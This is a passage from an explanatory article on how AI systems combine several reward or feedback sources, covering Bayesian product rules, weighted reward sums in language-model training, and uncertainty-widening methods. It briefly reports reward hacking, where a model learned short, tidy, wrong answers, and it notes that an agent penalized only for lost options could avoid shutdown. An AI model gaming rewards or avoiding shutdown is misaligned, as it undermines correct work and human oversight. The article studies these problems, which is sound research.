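| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
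| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 105.6 | 93.5 |

The combination scored highest or tied for highest on four of the six tasks, and no single source did well on all of them. Demonstrations alone beat the combination by 22 points on the lunar lander, so adding weaker sources to a strong one can lower the score. In the grid worlds, the researchers also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, ignoring differences that never affect which policy is best. The combination came closest in two worlds and second closest in the third. Its rewards also held up better than those from single sources when the grid worlds became less predictable after training.

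In these tests the combination had more data than any single source, which accounts for part of its lead. Baur and colleagues therefore ran the tests again with a fixed total of 64 pieces of feedback, or 256 for the lunar lander, and searched for the best way to divide them among the sources. The combination still scored close to the best result on the control tasks, including 112.4 on the lunar lander. In the grid worlds it dropped to 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3, while comparisons alone scored 70.0 and 74.5 in the last two. With little data, it was often better to take all the feedback from one informative source or a good pair.

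Training a separate reward model on each source and averaging the results scored 94.1 in the grid with sparse rewards, but only 54.9 with the cliff, 47.3 with the trap and 59.9 on the lunar lander. Separately trained models produce rewards on different scales, and averaging mixes those scales. Joint training avoids this because it fits one reward to all the sources.

The standard way to compute a posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, which draws many candidate reward functions in proportion to their probability. Sampling has to solve the decision problem again for each candidate, which makes it impractical for the control tasks. MAVRL performed at least as well as sampling and took under 5 seconds per grid world, compared with about 155 seconds for sampling.

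### What happened when one source was corrupted

Baur and colleagues then made one source much noisier than its model assumed. For example, their simulated demonstrator acted almost at random (β = 0.1), while the model still assumed β = 10.

When the researchers corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stops, the combination kept at least 90% of its normal score in every grid world. A learner with only the corrupted source usually did far worse. With sparse rewards, the score from comparisons alone fell from 80 to 20, while the combination with the same bad comparisons still scored 90. In these tests, the product rule let three good sources outweigh a bad one, as its supporters hope.

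With corrupted demonstrations, by contrast, the combination kept only 38% of its score in the world with the cliff and 50% in the one with sparse rewards, but 77% in the one with the trap. When all four sources were corrupted at once, it kept about as much in the first two worlds, 43% and 50%.

In the cliff world, the learner scored 38.1 with one corrupted demonstration and hundreds of sound observations from the other three sources. It would have done better without the demonstration, since uncorrupted stops alone scored 84.1 and uncorrupted comparisons alone scored 59.2. A model with β = 10 treats every action in a demonstration as nearly perfect, so fitting a random step distorts the reward a lot. If the objective also averages within each source, the number of sound observations can't offset this distortion.

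### How two confident sources produce an answer neither supports

The trouble goes deeper than one badly chosen setting. Suppose a reward has a single unknown number x, which is how many points cake is worth above toast. Alice's words suggest −3 and her choices suggest +3. Each source has a normal (bell-shaped) likelihood with a standard deviation of 1. The product rule multiplies the two curves, which adds their exponents:

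−½(x + 3)² − ½(x − 3)² = −x² − 9

The result is a normal distribution centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The system now assigns a high probability to Alice being almost indifferent between cake and toast. Yet 0 is three of each source's standard deviations away from that source's estimate. Taken alone, the source at +3 implies a probability of about 1 in 740 that the value is 0 or below, and the source at −3 implies the same probability that it is 0 or above.

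The posterior also doesn't show that the sources conflict. If both had pointed to 0, its centre and width would have been the same. The conflict affects only the constant −9, which makes the whole product tiny, and the rescaling step of Bayes' rule removes that constant. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this objection against the product rule in reward learning. When a wrong assumption causes the conflict, every candidate reward has a very low likelihood under at least one source, and they expect the result to be "garbage after normalization".

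*Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) describes a well-known statistical problem in which the posterior concentrates on values that no source of information supports. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the effect to the thin tails of the normal distribution. The probability of an error falls so quickly with its size that two moderate errors are far more probable than one large one.

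A defender of the product rule can answer that 0 is the right conclusion if the models are right, because two errors of three standard deviations would then be the best explanation. But each error alone has a chance of about 1 in 370, so a modeller who sees both at once has good reason to doubt the models.

### Learning how reliable each source is

One reply is to measure β instead of guessing it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this with a calibration phase in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave a person a known reward to pursue, collected feedback, and found the β that made each kind of feedback most probable.

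In simulations with noisily rational people, estimating β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards worked about as well as knowing the true β. Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. If a person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices at any β. But if they once pick an option worth one point less than the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10. This is how a single bad demonstration can do so much harm in MAVRL.

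Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people in a grid world with slippery controls, which made demonstrations difficult and comparisons easy. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the system could choose between the two kinds of feedback. Their simulations cast doubt on the rule of starting with demonstrations, because comparisons were more informative when people were very erratic, even with the same β for both. An erratic demonstrator may take any of many paths, most of which reveal little, while a well-chosen comparison leaves out the uninformative options.

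In the example with two curves, suppose calibration shows that Alice's words have a standard deviation of 3. The centre of the posterior then moves to 2.4, close to her choices. If both sources have a standard deviation of 3, the centre stays at 0, but the posterior's standard deviation grows to 2.1, which removes the false confidence.

Fitting β requires calibration data, and Ghosal and colleagues concede that their method assumes a researcher can get a person to pursue a known reward. That may work when the goal is to reach a coloured square in a grid, but it is hard to see how to calibrate Alice's statements about eating well. A single β also measures only the amount of error, not its direction. Fitting it helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who fixated on intense moments, but not with those who misjudged the chances of good outcomes. In some of the most biased cases,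 every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well, and no value of β could reveal the true one.

### Allowing for large errors

Another response is to use a likelihood with heavier tails, under which a large error is unusual but not almost impossible. The most common choice is Student's t-distribution, which is close to a normal distribution in the middle but falls off more slowly in the tails.

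If both of Alice's sources have Student likelihoods with four degrees of freedom, the posterior has two low peaks near −2.2 and +2.2, and the density at 0 is two thirds as high as at the peaks. If the sources are further apart, at −10 and +10, the density at 0 falls below 1% of its value at the peaks. The posterior then implies that one source or the other is roughly right, which is much more sensible than confidence in a value midway between them.

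This still doesn't determine which source should prevail. Gagnon's method settles the conflict only because it assumes that the data are trustworthy and gives heavy tails to the prior information alone. A designer who wants Alice's choices to prevail over her words would also have to decide in advance which source to trust. With several sources of the same type, heavy tails favour the larger group that agrees, even if that group is wrong. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (Hayashi, 2020) explains why the larger group prevails when some data points lie far from the rest.

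Heavy tails also help least when a source is overconfident. Gagnon shows that Student tails only partly remove the influence of a source centred in the wrong place, and fail when a source's stated error is far too small. As that error shrinks to zero, the source's distribution collapses to a single point and the tails no longer help. Modelling a random demonstrator with β = 10 creates a similar problem. Gagnon proposes a distribution whose tails stay constant, which handles both kinds of conflict in regression, but nobody seems to have tried it on rewards. MAVRL would also need a different encoder, because it describes each reward with a single normal distribution, which cannot have two peaks.

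### Testing for conflict before combining

A system could also check whether the sources are compatible before combining them. One method, called node-splitting, estimates the shared quantity from one source and again from all the others, then tests whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. In the example, they differ by 6, and the standard deviation of that difference is 1.4. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100,000, so the test would detect the conflict, which the posterior does not show.

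Real cases are less clear. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, developed a version that looks for particular kinds of wrong assumption, such as too little allowance for variation. They simulated five groups of data and moved one group about three standard deviations away from the rest. Their two summary measures gave values of 0.020 and 0.062 for that group, and node-splitting gave 0.057. Only the first value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so only one of the three methods would have flagged the conflict. All three flagged it when the shift was four standard deviations.

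The tests also take a lot of computation, because checking each source requires refitting the model. For rewards, each fit may involve solving the decision problem many times.

A positive result does not identify the cause of the conflict either. Yang and colleagues applied their method to a model of influenza in the UK that combined data on doctors' consultations, hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths. The method found signs of conflict around the intensive-care data for older patients. It would have taken further work to tell whether the cause was the data themselves, the assumptions about how illness progresses, or the way the model grouped ages. With only two sources, the test is also symmetric, so it can show that Alice's words and choices are incompatible but not which of them to doubt. The robot would know not to multiply the likelihoods, but it would still need another rule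 for deciding what to make for breakfast.

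## Second view, add the rewards with chosen weights

A simpler way to combine sources is to turn each one into a reward function, choose a weight for each, and add them up:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Adding weighted rewards is the standard form of reward-space combination, which combines sources using the numbers their reward functions give. It needs no model of how people make mistakes. The total is a single number, so ordinary training methods can maximize it, and each extra source adds just one term. The weights also make the trade-off explicit. If a designer gives correctness a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, anyone can see that one point of correctness counts as much as two points of brevity, and can object. In the product rule, the same trade-off depends on noise settings such as β, which few people would recognise as value judgements.

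### Harsanyi's theorem

The main theoretical argument for adding comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how a society should rank its options when its members have different preferences. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory. Every outcome has a utility number for that person, who prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
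2. Society's preferences follow expected utility theory too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two options, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the result in several ways.

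These conditions alone allow negative weights. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato lists conditions that rule them out. If society must also rank one option at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If society must prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. On society's scale, bananas for both are worth 1 and coconuts for both are worth 0. Now compare two ways of using a coin:

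- **Shared luck:** heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
- **Split luck:** heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the two options, so society must be too. Half the social value of both fruits together must therefore equal half the social value of Ann's apple alone plus half the social value of Bob's strawberry alone. Doubling both sides shows that the social value of the two fruits together is the sum of their separate social values. If Ann rates an apple at 0.8, Bob rates a strawberry at 0.5, and each person has a weight of 0.5, the two fruits together are worth 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

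Anyone who rejects the sum must reject a step in this argument. Someone who cares about equality might prefer shared luck, because split luck always leaves one person with a coconut. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who accept the Pareto condition when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky, and others who reject part of expected utility theory. Relaxing the Pareto conditions slightly makes little difference. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a group's ranking nearly respects unanimity, its utility function stays close to a weighted sum.

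*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that the theorem doesn't determine the weights. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, according to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). Suppose Ann expects rain tomorrow, Bob expects sun, and there is one cake. Both would rather give it to Ann if it rains and to Bob if it doesn't than toss a coin for it. Maximizing a fixed weighted sum doesn't favor that deal, because it gives the cake to whoever has the larger weight, whatever the weather. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves more generally that when beliefs differ, a fixed sum can miss deals that everyone would prefer. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler recover the weighted sum by modifying the unanimity condition.

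### Why the theorem does not cover faulty estimates

The theorem combines the utilities of several people, and each utility function is correct by definition because it describes what that person prefers. But Alice's words and choices are two estimates of what one person wants, and at least one is wrong. A weighted sum would let the wrong estimate influence the decision as if it were another person's utility function.

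The Pareto condition is also no longer compelling. If Ann and Bob are both indifferent to a vase, and only their preferences matter, then society has no reason to care about the vase. But Alice may still care about the vase even if two estimates of her reward both give it zero weight. This is how a sum could break an agreement in the earlier example with three options.

The earlier argument for acting on the average of the remaining rewards also supports adding weighted reward estimates if exactly one estimate is right, they all share a common scale, and the system has to act before it can learn more. Each weight is then the probability that its estimate is right. A designer who picks weights by hand usually bases them on something else, such as how much each goal matters.

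*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how writers on AI alignment have used Harsanyi's theorem to justify combining several people's preferences in a weighted sum. It argues that other rules may often work better in practice, even for someone who accepts the weighted sum as an ideal.

### How language-model training adds rewards

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In 2025 and 2026, the score was often a sum of several kinds of reward. A verifier checks an answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. A learned reward model predicts how people would rate a response. Format rules check whether the response has the required format, and length penalties lower the scores of long answers.

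A widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (total reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, document one such recipe in full. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps, with 16 responses per problem. Each response received three rewards:

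- the fraction of test cases that its code passed, from 0 to 1
- 1 if it passed every test and stayed within the target length, otherwise 0
- 1 if the code ran without errors, otherwise 0

With equal weights, a correct and concise response scores 3, and a correct response that is too long scores 2. A program that runs cleanly but fails every test scores 1, which is more than the 0.9 for a program that passes nine tests out of ten and crashes on the last. This trade-off is explicit in the formula, but a designer may not notice it until a model exploits it.

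The recipe improved the model on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The average share of tests passed rose from 47.3% to 65.6%, and the share of programs with errors fell from 29.7% to 3.9%.

### What a fixed sum loses

Any sum discards information, since different sets of scores can have the same total. Suppose a model answers a maths question twice, and each answer earns a point for being correct, a point for using the required format and a point for being short. One answer is correct but long and badly formatted, so it scores (1, 0, 0). The other is well formatted but long and wrong, so it scores (0, 1, 0). Both total 1, and if they are the only two in the group, both have an advantage of 0, so training doesn't favour the correct one. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted would score higher than either, with a total of 2.

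Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in training. With equal weights, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 between steps 35 and 40, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to write short, tidy, wrong answers. Once most responses were like this, few groups contained a correct answer to learn from.

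A tie can be correct, since anyone who accepts a trade-off must be indifferent between some pairs of outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem assumes this indifference. In the maths case, though, nobody thought good format made up for a wrong answer. The equal weights were a default, and training moved towards whatever was easiest to improve.

Differences in scale cause another problem. In a tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, where a model has to call outside programs, the format reward was 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. With equal weights, correctness could change the total six times as much as format could. The scale of a learned reward also depends on the assumed β, so a source can dominate the sum for a reason unrelated to its importance.

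Adjusting the weights doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues trained a maths model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments), then tried lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model kept its answers short at all three weights because this was much easier than getting them right. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the limit's effect.

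A single sum also leaves no uncertainty about the reward. In the earlier breakfast example, Alice's words give the toast policy a score of 5 and the cake policy 0.8, while her choices give them 1 and 4.4, respectively. The sums are 6 for toast and 5.2 for cake, so the robot makes toast, and nothing in the totals shows that the sources conflict.

Suppose the robot instead keeps both rewards and gives each a 50% chance of being right. Always making toast then scores 3 on average. If the robot could first find out which reward is right, it would average (5 + 4.4) ÷ 2 = 4.7, so a reliable answer from Alice would add 1.7 points. A robot that has only the sum gains nothing by asking about her preferences, because no answer could change what it does.

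Combining people's preferences can produce more than one weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, let each person have a set of utility functions, to allow for undecided preferences. Under their unanimity condition, each combination of those functions has its own weighted sum, so the group's indecision remains after the utilities are added. Language-model training normally produces only one weighted sum.

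### Normalising each reward before adding

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, changes the order of the calculation:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group average and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Add the results, with weights if the designer wants them.
3. Normalise these sums again across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

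This solves the scale problem. Multiplying one reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so the result is the same. It also preserves some distinctions that GRPO loses. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of +0.71 and the other −0.71, whether the better one wins on both rewards or wins on one and ties on the other. Before the final normalisation, GDPO gives ±0.71 for one win and ±1.41 for two.

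On the tool-calling task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% compared with 76.3%. A small maths model started with 29.8% accuracy on AIME and 91.5% of its answers over the length limit. GRPO reduced the share of overlong answers to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%, while GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. Other groups soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent.

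GDPO doesn't resolve a conflict of values. If one response scores (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each is better on one reward and worse on the other, so both still have an advantage of 0. Giving the rewards equal spread also doesn't make them equally important. If one of 16 responses is correct and half are well formatted, the gap after normalisation is 4 between a correct and an incorrect answer, and 1.9 between good and bad format. If half the answers were correct, the two gaps would be equal. The exchange rate between the rewards therefore depends on how rare success is in each group, without anyone having chosen it.

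Liu and colleagues enforced a priority by changing the length reward so that a short answer earned it only if it was also correct. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME then rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects. The improvement came from their decision to put correctness first, a priority that normalisation could not have determined.

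### Leaving out contested responses

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, go a step further and remove conflicting responses from training. Their method, GD²PO, normalises each reward as GDPO does, then checks whether the rewards agree about each response. The strict version drops any response that is above average on one reward and below average on another. A softer version computes how much of the signal survives the addition:

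agreement = |sum of the weighted advantages| ÷ sum of their absolute values

A response with advantages of 1 and −0.2 has an agreement of 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 0.67. The method keeps it if the threshold is 0.5 but drops it at 0.8. The method also makes smaller updates for prompts with few remaining responses.

On tool calling with two rewards, the strict version was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, depending on the model, but repeated runs of the same method varied by more than that. On helpfulness and safety, the strict version had an average score of 5.70 for one model, compared with 5.60 for GDPO.

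This method discards conflicts between values. If an answer to a risky question is useful but harmful, the model learns nothing directly from it, and its behaviour in such cases depends on what it learned from easier ones. Discarding conflicts may be sensible when they are noise. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, however, the conflicts persisted throughout training, which suggests that many of them were real.

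An independent comparison of GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO found only small differences. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each method. The resulting models scored between 5.11 and 5.17 for usefulness and between 6.41 and 6.46 for harmlessness. On maths, all three methods made answers much shorter but reduced accuracy from about 66% to between 59% and 61%.

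The paper's method, ORPG, computes a separate update to the model for each reward and then reconciles them. It scored 5.59 for usefulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, and raised maths accuracy slightly, to 66.7%. Most of the gain on usefulness and harmlessness came from adjusting the relative size of updates that already pointed in compatible directions. Without the rule for conflicting updates, usefulness fell only to 5.56, so much of the apparent conflict between rewards in these experiments was a problem of balance. When updates do conflict, the designer has to specify whether one reward has priority.

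### Moving weight to lagging rewards

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, changes the weights during training. It keeps a running record of each reward and computes a priority from three signals:

priority = shortfall × volatility × lack of progress

The shortfall signal is large when a reward's average is below the average of the others. The volatility signal is large when the reward varies a lot relative to its average, and the progress signal is large when the reward has stalled or fallen. The method then rescales the priorities so that the weights average 1. If correctness averages 0.1, format and length average 0.9, and volatility and progress are the same for all three rewards, the default settings give correctness a weight of 2.56 and the others 0.22 each. A correct but long and untidy answer then scores 2.56, while a short,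 tidy, wrong one scores 0.44.

The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on maths and averaged its scores over three benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP gained 23 points in accuracy over fixed weights but lost about 24 on format and on length, and its average over the three criteria was lower. It is still the better result for people who care mainly about correct answers, as most do in maths. A fixed weighting of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for the others reached only 45.9% accuracy, so changing the weights during training raised accuracy more than moderately favouring it with fixed weights. On open-ended questions, where helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly improved together, the average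 rose only from 78.9 to 79.5.

The rule works well here because the lagging reward was also the most important one, but it doesn't account for importance unless a designer specifies it. If a model's helpfulness score is low because the model correctly refuses dangerous requests, AMRP would put more weight on helpfulness and so push the model to comply. Yuan and colleagues leave strongly conflicting rewards to future work and warn that their method does not check whether the rewards are right.

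### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that adding rewards forces different goals to compete in every update. Their method, PRISM, from July 2026, trains one policy for each reward and a shared negative policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. All the policies use the same language model with a different learned prefix. When the model writes, each policy assigns a score to every possible next token, and PRISM combines these scores:

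combined score = α₁ × score₁ + … + αₙ × scoreₙ − γ × negative score

The sum of the positive weights, minus γ, must equal 1. One can choose the weights after training, which is the method's main practical advantage. A test on tool calling used rewards for correctness, format and longer reasoning. One reward had a weight of 0.55, the other two had 0.25 each, and γ was 0.05. The model did best on whichever measure had the largest weight.

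On two sets of science questions, PRISM raised the overall score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 62.7, versus 45.0 for the best competing method. Most of that gain came from format. Accuracy was about 2 points higher on one set and 5 on the other. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the overall score was 69.3 versus 68.7. On helpfulness and safety, PRISM gained between 0.04 and 0.15 points on three test sets.

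PRISM's derivation starts from a weighted sum of rewards, although the method looks like behaviour-space combination, which operates on the behaviour that the rewards produce. In theory, each policy makes a response more likely in proportion to exp(η × its reward), where η sets the strength of the effect. Adding the policies' scores multiplies these factors, which adds the rewards in the exponent. At the optimum, the combined policy therefore maximizes the sum of the rewards with weights α₁ to αₙ, minus a penalty for failing on any one of them, while staying close to the starting policy. The gains come from how PRISM trains the policies, not from a new way to handle conflicting goals.

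The method lets people change the trade-off without retraining the model, which is useful when they want different things. But if one policy learned from Alice's words and another from her choices, someone would still have to set the two weights, and the method offers no way to determine which source reflects what she wants.

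## Third view, widen the uncertainty when sources conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a system should become less confident when its sources conflict. At least one source must rest on a wrong assumption, so the system should spread its belief over a wider range of reward functions and avoid steps it can't undo until it learns more. The product rule and the weighted sum, by contrast, can both turn a sharp conflict into one confident answer.

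If the models of both sources are right, a broader distribution only makes the robot hesitate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept this drawback because a perfect model of human behaviour is very hard to build.

A robot also has to act before it knows everything people want. As they point out, people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake.

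### Keeping options open

Option value is the benefit of still being able to choose later, such as what to make from a jar of flour.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues protect option value by adapting attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) developed in *Conservative Agency* for agents whose reward may be wrong. The agent has a main reward and a set of auxiliary rewards. Before each action, it compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary reward after that action with how well it could after doing nothing for one step. It then subtracts the total change, multiplied by a caution setting λ, from the main reward. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble the true reward. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated ones were enough to stop an agent from causing side effects, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

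The 2021 version takes its auxiliary rewards from the combined distribution instead of generating them at random. It also counts only losses:

impact of an action = average over rewards R of max(best total under R after doing nothing − best total under R after the action, 0)

At each step, the robot picks the action with the highest value of:

expected total reward − λ × impact

In the original method, the penalty is part of the reward, so it counts against any plan that would eventually use up the flour, including the harmless early steps. In the 2021 version, the penalty applies only when the robot chooses its next action, so the robot can start on such a plan and pause just before the step that would destroy an option.

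However, counting only losses removes a safeguard. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains because a person may be about to shut the agent down. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. The cooking robot has no off switch, so the 2021 experiment could not reveal this problem.

### Three other requirements

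If the robot protects only the rewards in its distribution, it matters a lot which rewards the distribution includes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set three conditions in addition to the informativeness requirement.

The support should include all recombined rewards, to protect against errors in individual features. If the robot will stay in the environment where it learned, it is acceptable for the support to include only rewards that lead to the same behaviour as each recombined reward.

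The distribution should also cover intermediate trade-offs, where a trade-off is the ratio of two features' weights. Alice might talk as if a serving of toast were worth three cakes but choose as if it were worth a third of a cake. If her words and her choices both exaggerate, the truth could be anywhere in between. This matters most for a system that learns by asking questions, because no answer can raise the probability of a trade-off that started at zero.

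The last condition is balance, which means that the behaviour w₁ favours and the behaviour w₂ favours should have roughly equal probability in the distribution. If 95% of the probability were on rewards that favour toast, the loss of the cake option would count for only 5% in the average, and the robot would probably go ahead and make toast. Balance protects the less prominent option, but if a thousand observations support toast and one supports cake, equal probabilities are a poor estimate of what Alice wants.

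### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) extends inverse reward design to two rewards. It assumes that each reward produces nearly optimal behaviour for some task in the training environment, though the tasks may differ. It then looks for single rewards that would explain a mixture of the two behaviours. MIRD therefore combines behaviours, whereas mixing language-model policies amounts to adding rewards.

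MIRD produces one reward function in three steps:

1. Draw a mixing share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs in the environment. Each run follows the policy for w₁ with probability b and the policy for w₂ otherwise.
3. Fit one reward to the whole set of runs, as if a single person with a single reward had produced them.

Repeating these steps many times gives a distribution over reward functions. The share comes from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. In the experiments both of its parameters were 0.5, which favours extreme shares, with about 41% of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. With ten runs per draw, about 35% of the sets would contain behaviour from only one source.

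The spread of the fitted rewards depends on how much the two behaviours differ. If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, every mixture is that behaviour, so every fitted reward leads to it too. If one input leads to cake and the other to toast, some fitted rewards favour cake, some favour toast, and some are close to indifferent.

### Fitting one reward to a mixture

The third step uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common way to infer a reward from demonstrations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives it from a matching problem. Among all policies whose feature expectations equal those of the demonstrations, the method picks the one that acts as randomly as possible at each step, so that it adds no pattern the demonstrations don't require.

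Solving this problem assigns a price to each feature, and the prices turn out to work as reward weights. The policy that solves it is the noisily rational one:

P(action) = exp(Q − V)

Here Q is the immediate reward of an action plus the average V of the situations it can lead to. V is a soft maximum of Q, computed as the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all available actions. Ordinary planning is the same except that it uses the largest Q.

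The algorithm finds the weights by trial and adjustment:

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature total in the demonstrations − feature total under the current policy)

Suppose each demonstration contains one choice between cake and toast, and cake is the choice in 70% of them. With all weights at zero, the policy chooses cake only half the time, so the weight on cake rises and the weight on toast falls. The weights stop changing when cake is worth 0.85 points more than toast, because a noisily rational planner with β = 1 then chooses cake 70% of the time. In general, they stop changing only when the policy's total for every feature matches the total in the demonstrations.

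In the three-option example, suppose half the runs end at A (1, 0, 1) and half at B (0, 1, 1), so the average features are (0.5, 0.5, 1). Any use of the compromise C (0.9, 0.9, 0) would pull the third average below 1, so a fitted reward that matches these averages has to make C very unlikely. Weights of (0, 0, 10) nearly match them. They give A and B 10 points each and C none, so a noisily rational planner picks C about once in 44,000 choices. The fitted reward values the third feature highly, even though both inputs gave it a weight of zero, because that is the simplest explanation for runs that always end with it.

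### The two main theorems

The first theorem states that the behaviour of every reward in the MIRD distribution lies between the behaviours of the two inputs. Let D be the set of simulated runs and suppose a share b of them follow w₁. The average feature totals of the set are:

F(D) = b × F(w₁) + (1 − b) × F(w₂)

The fitted reward w has the feature expectations of the runs it was fitted to, so F(w) = F(D). Substituting gives the theorem:

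F(w) = b × F(w₁) + (1 − b) × F(w₂)

If both inputs use two jars of flour on average, this formula gives two jars for every value of b, so MIRD satisfies the strong version of the informativeness requirement. Averaging the formula over all draws also gives balance when the two parameters of the Beta distribution are equal, because b is then 0.5 on average and neither behaviour has an advantage.

The second theorem limits how badly the robot can do. Let t be the true weights, which nobody knows. The true score of the behaviour that w produces is t · F(w), the sum of its feature totals multiplied by their true weights. By the first theorem:

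t · F(w) = b × [t · F(w₁)] + (1 − b) × [t · F(w₂)]

This is a weighted average of the two inputs' true scores, so it can't be lower than the smaller score. Following any reward from the distribution is therefore at least as good as following the worse input.

The weighted sum has no such floor. Suppose the true weights in the three-option example are (1, 0, 2), because the third feature is a vase that Alice cares about. A is then worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 0.9. Summing the inputs leads to C, which is worse than the option either input would have led to alone, while MIRD guarantees at least 2. If the vase is worthless and the true weights are (1, 0, 0), C is still worth 0.9, but MIRD guarantees only 0, the value of B. The floor also doesn't help when both inputs are bad.

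### What the proofs assume

The matching step is exact only with an unlimited number of runs. In the earlier kitchen, cakes fail one time in ten, so baking on two days produces 1.8 cakes on average, and no policy does better. But if we simulate ten runs, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 cakes fails, and the set then averages 2 cakes per run, which no policy can match. Gleave and Toyer note more generally that a finite set of demonstrations may not follow the environment's true probabilities, so fitting a reward by maximum likelihood, as MIRD does, matches the feature totals only approximately. They consider the approximation reasonable for large sets.

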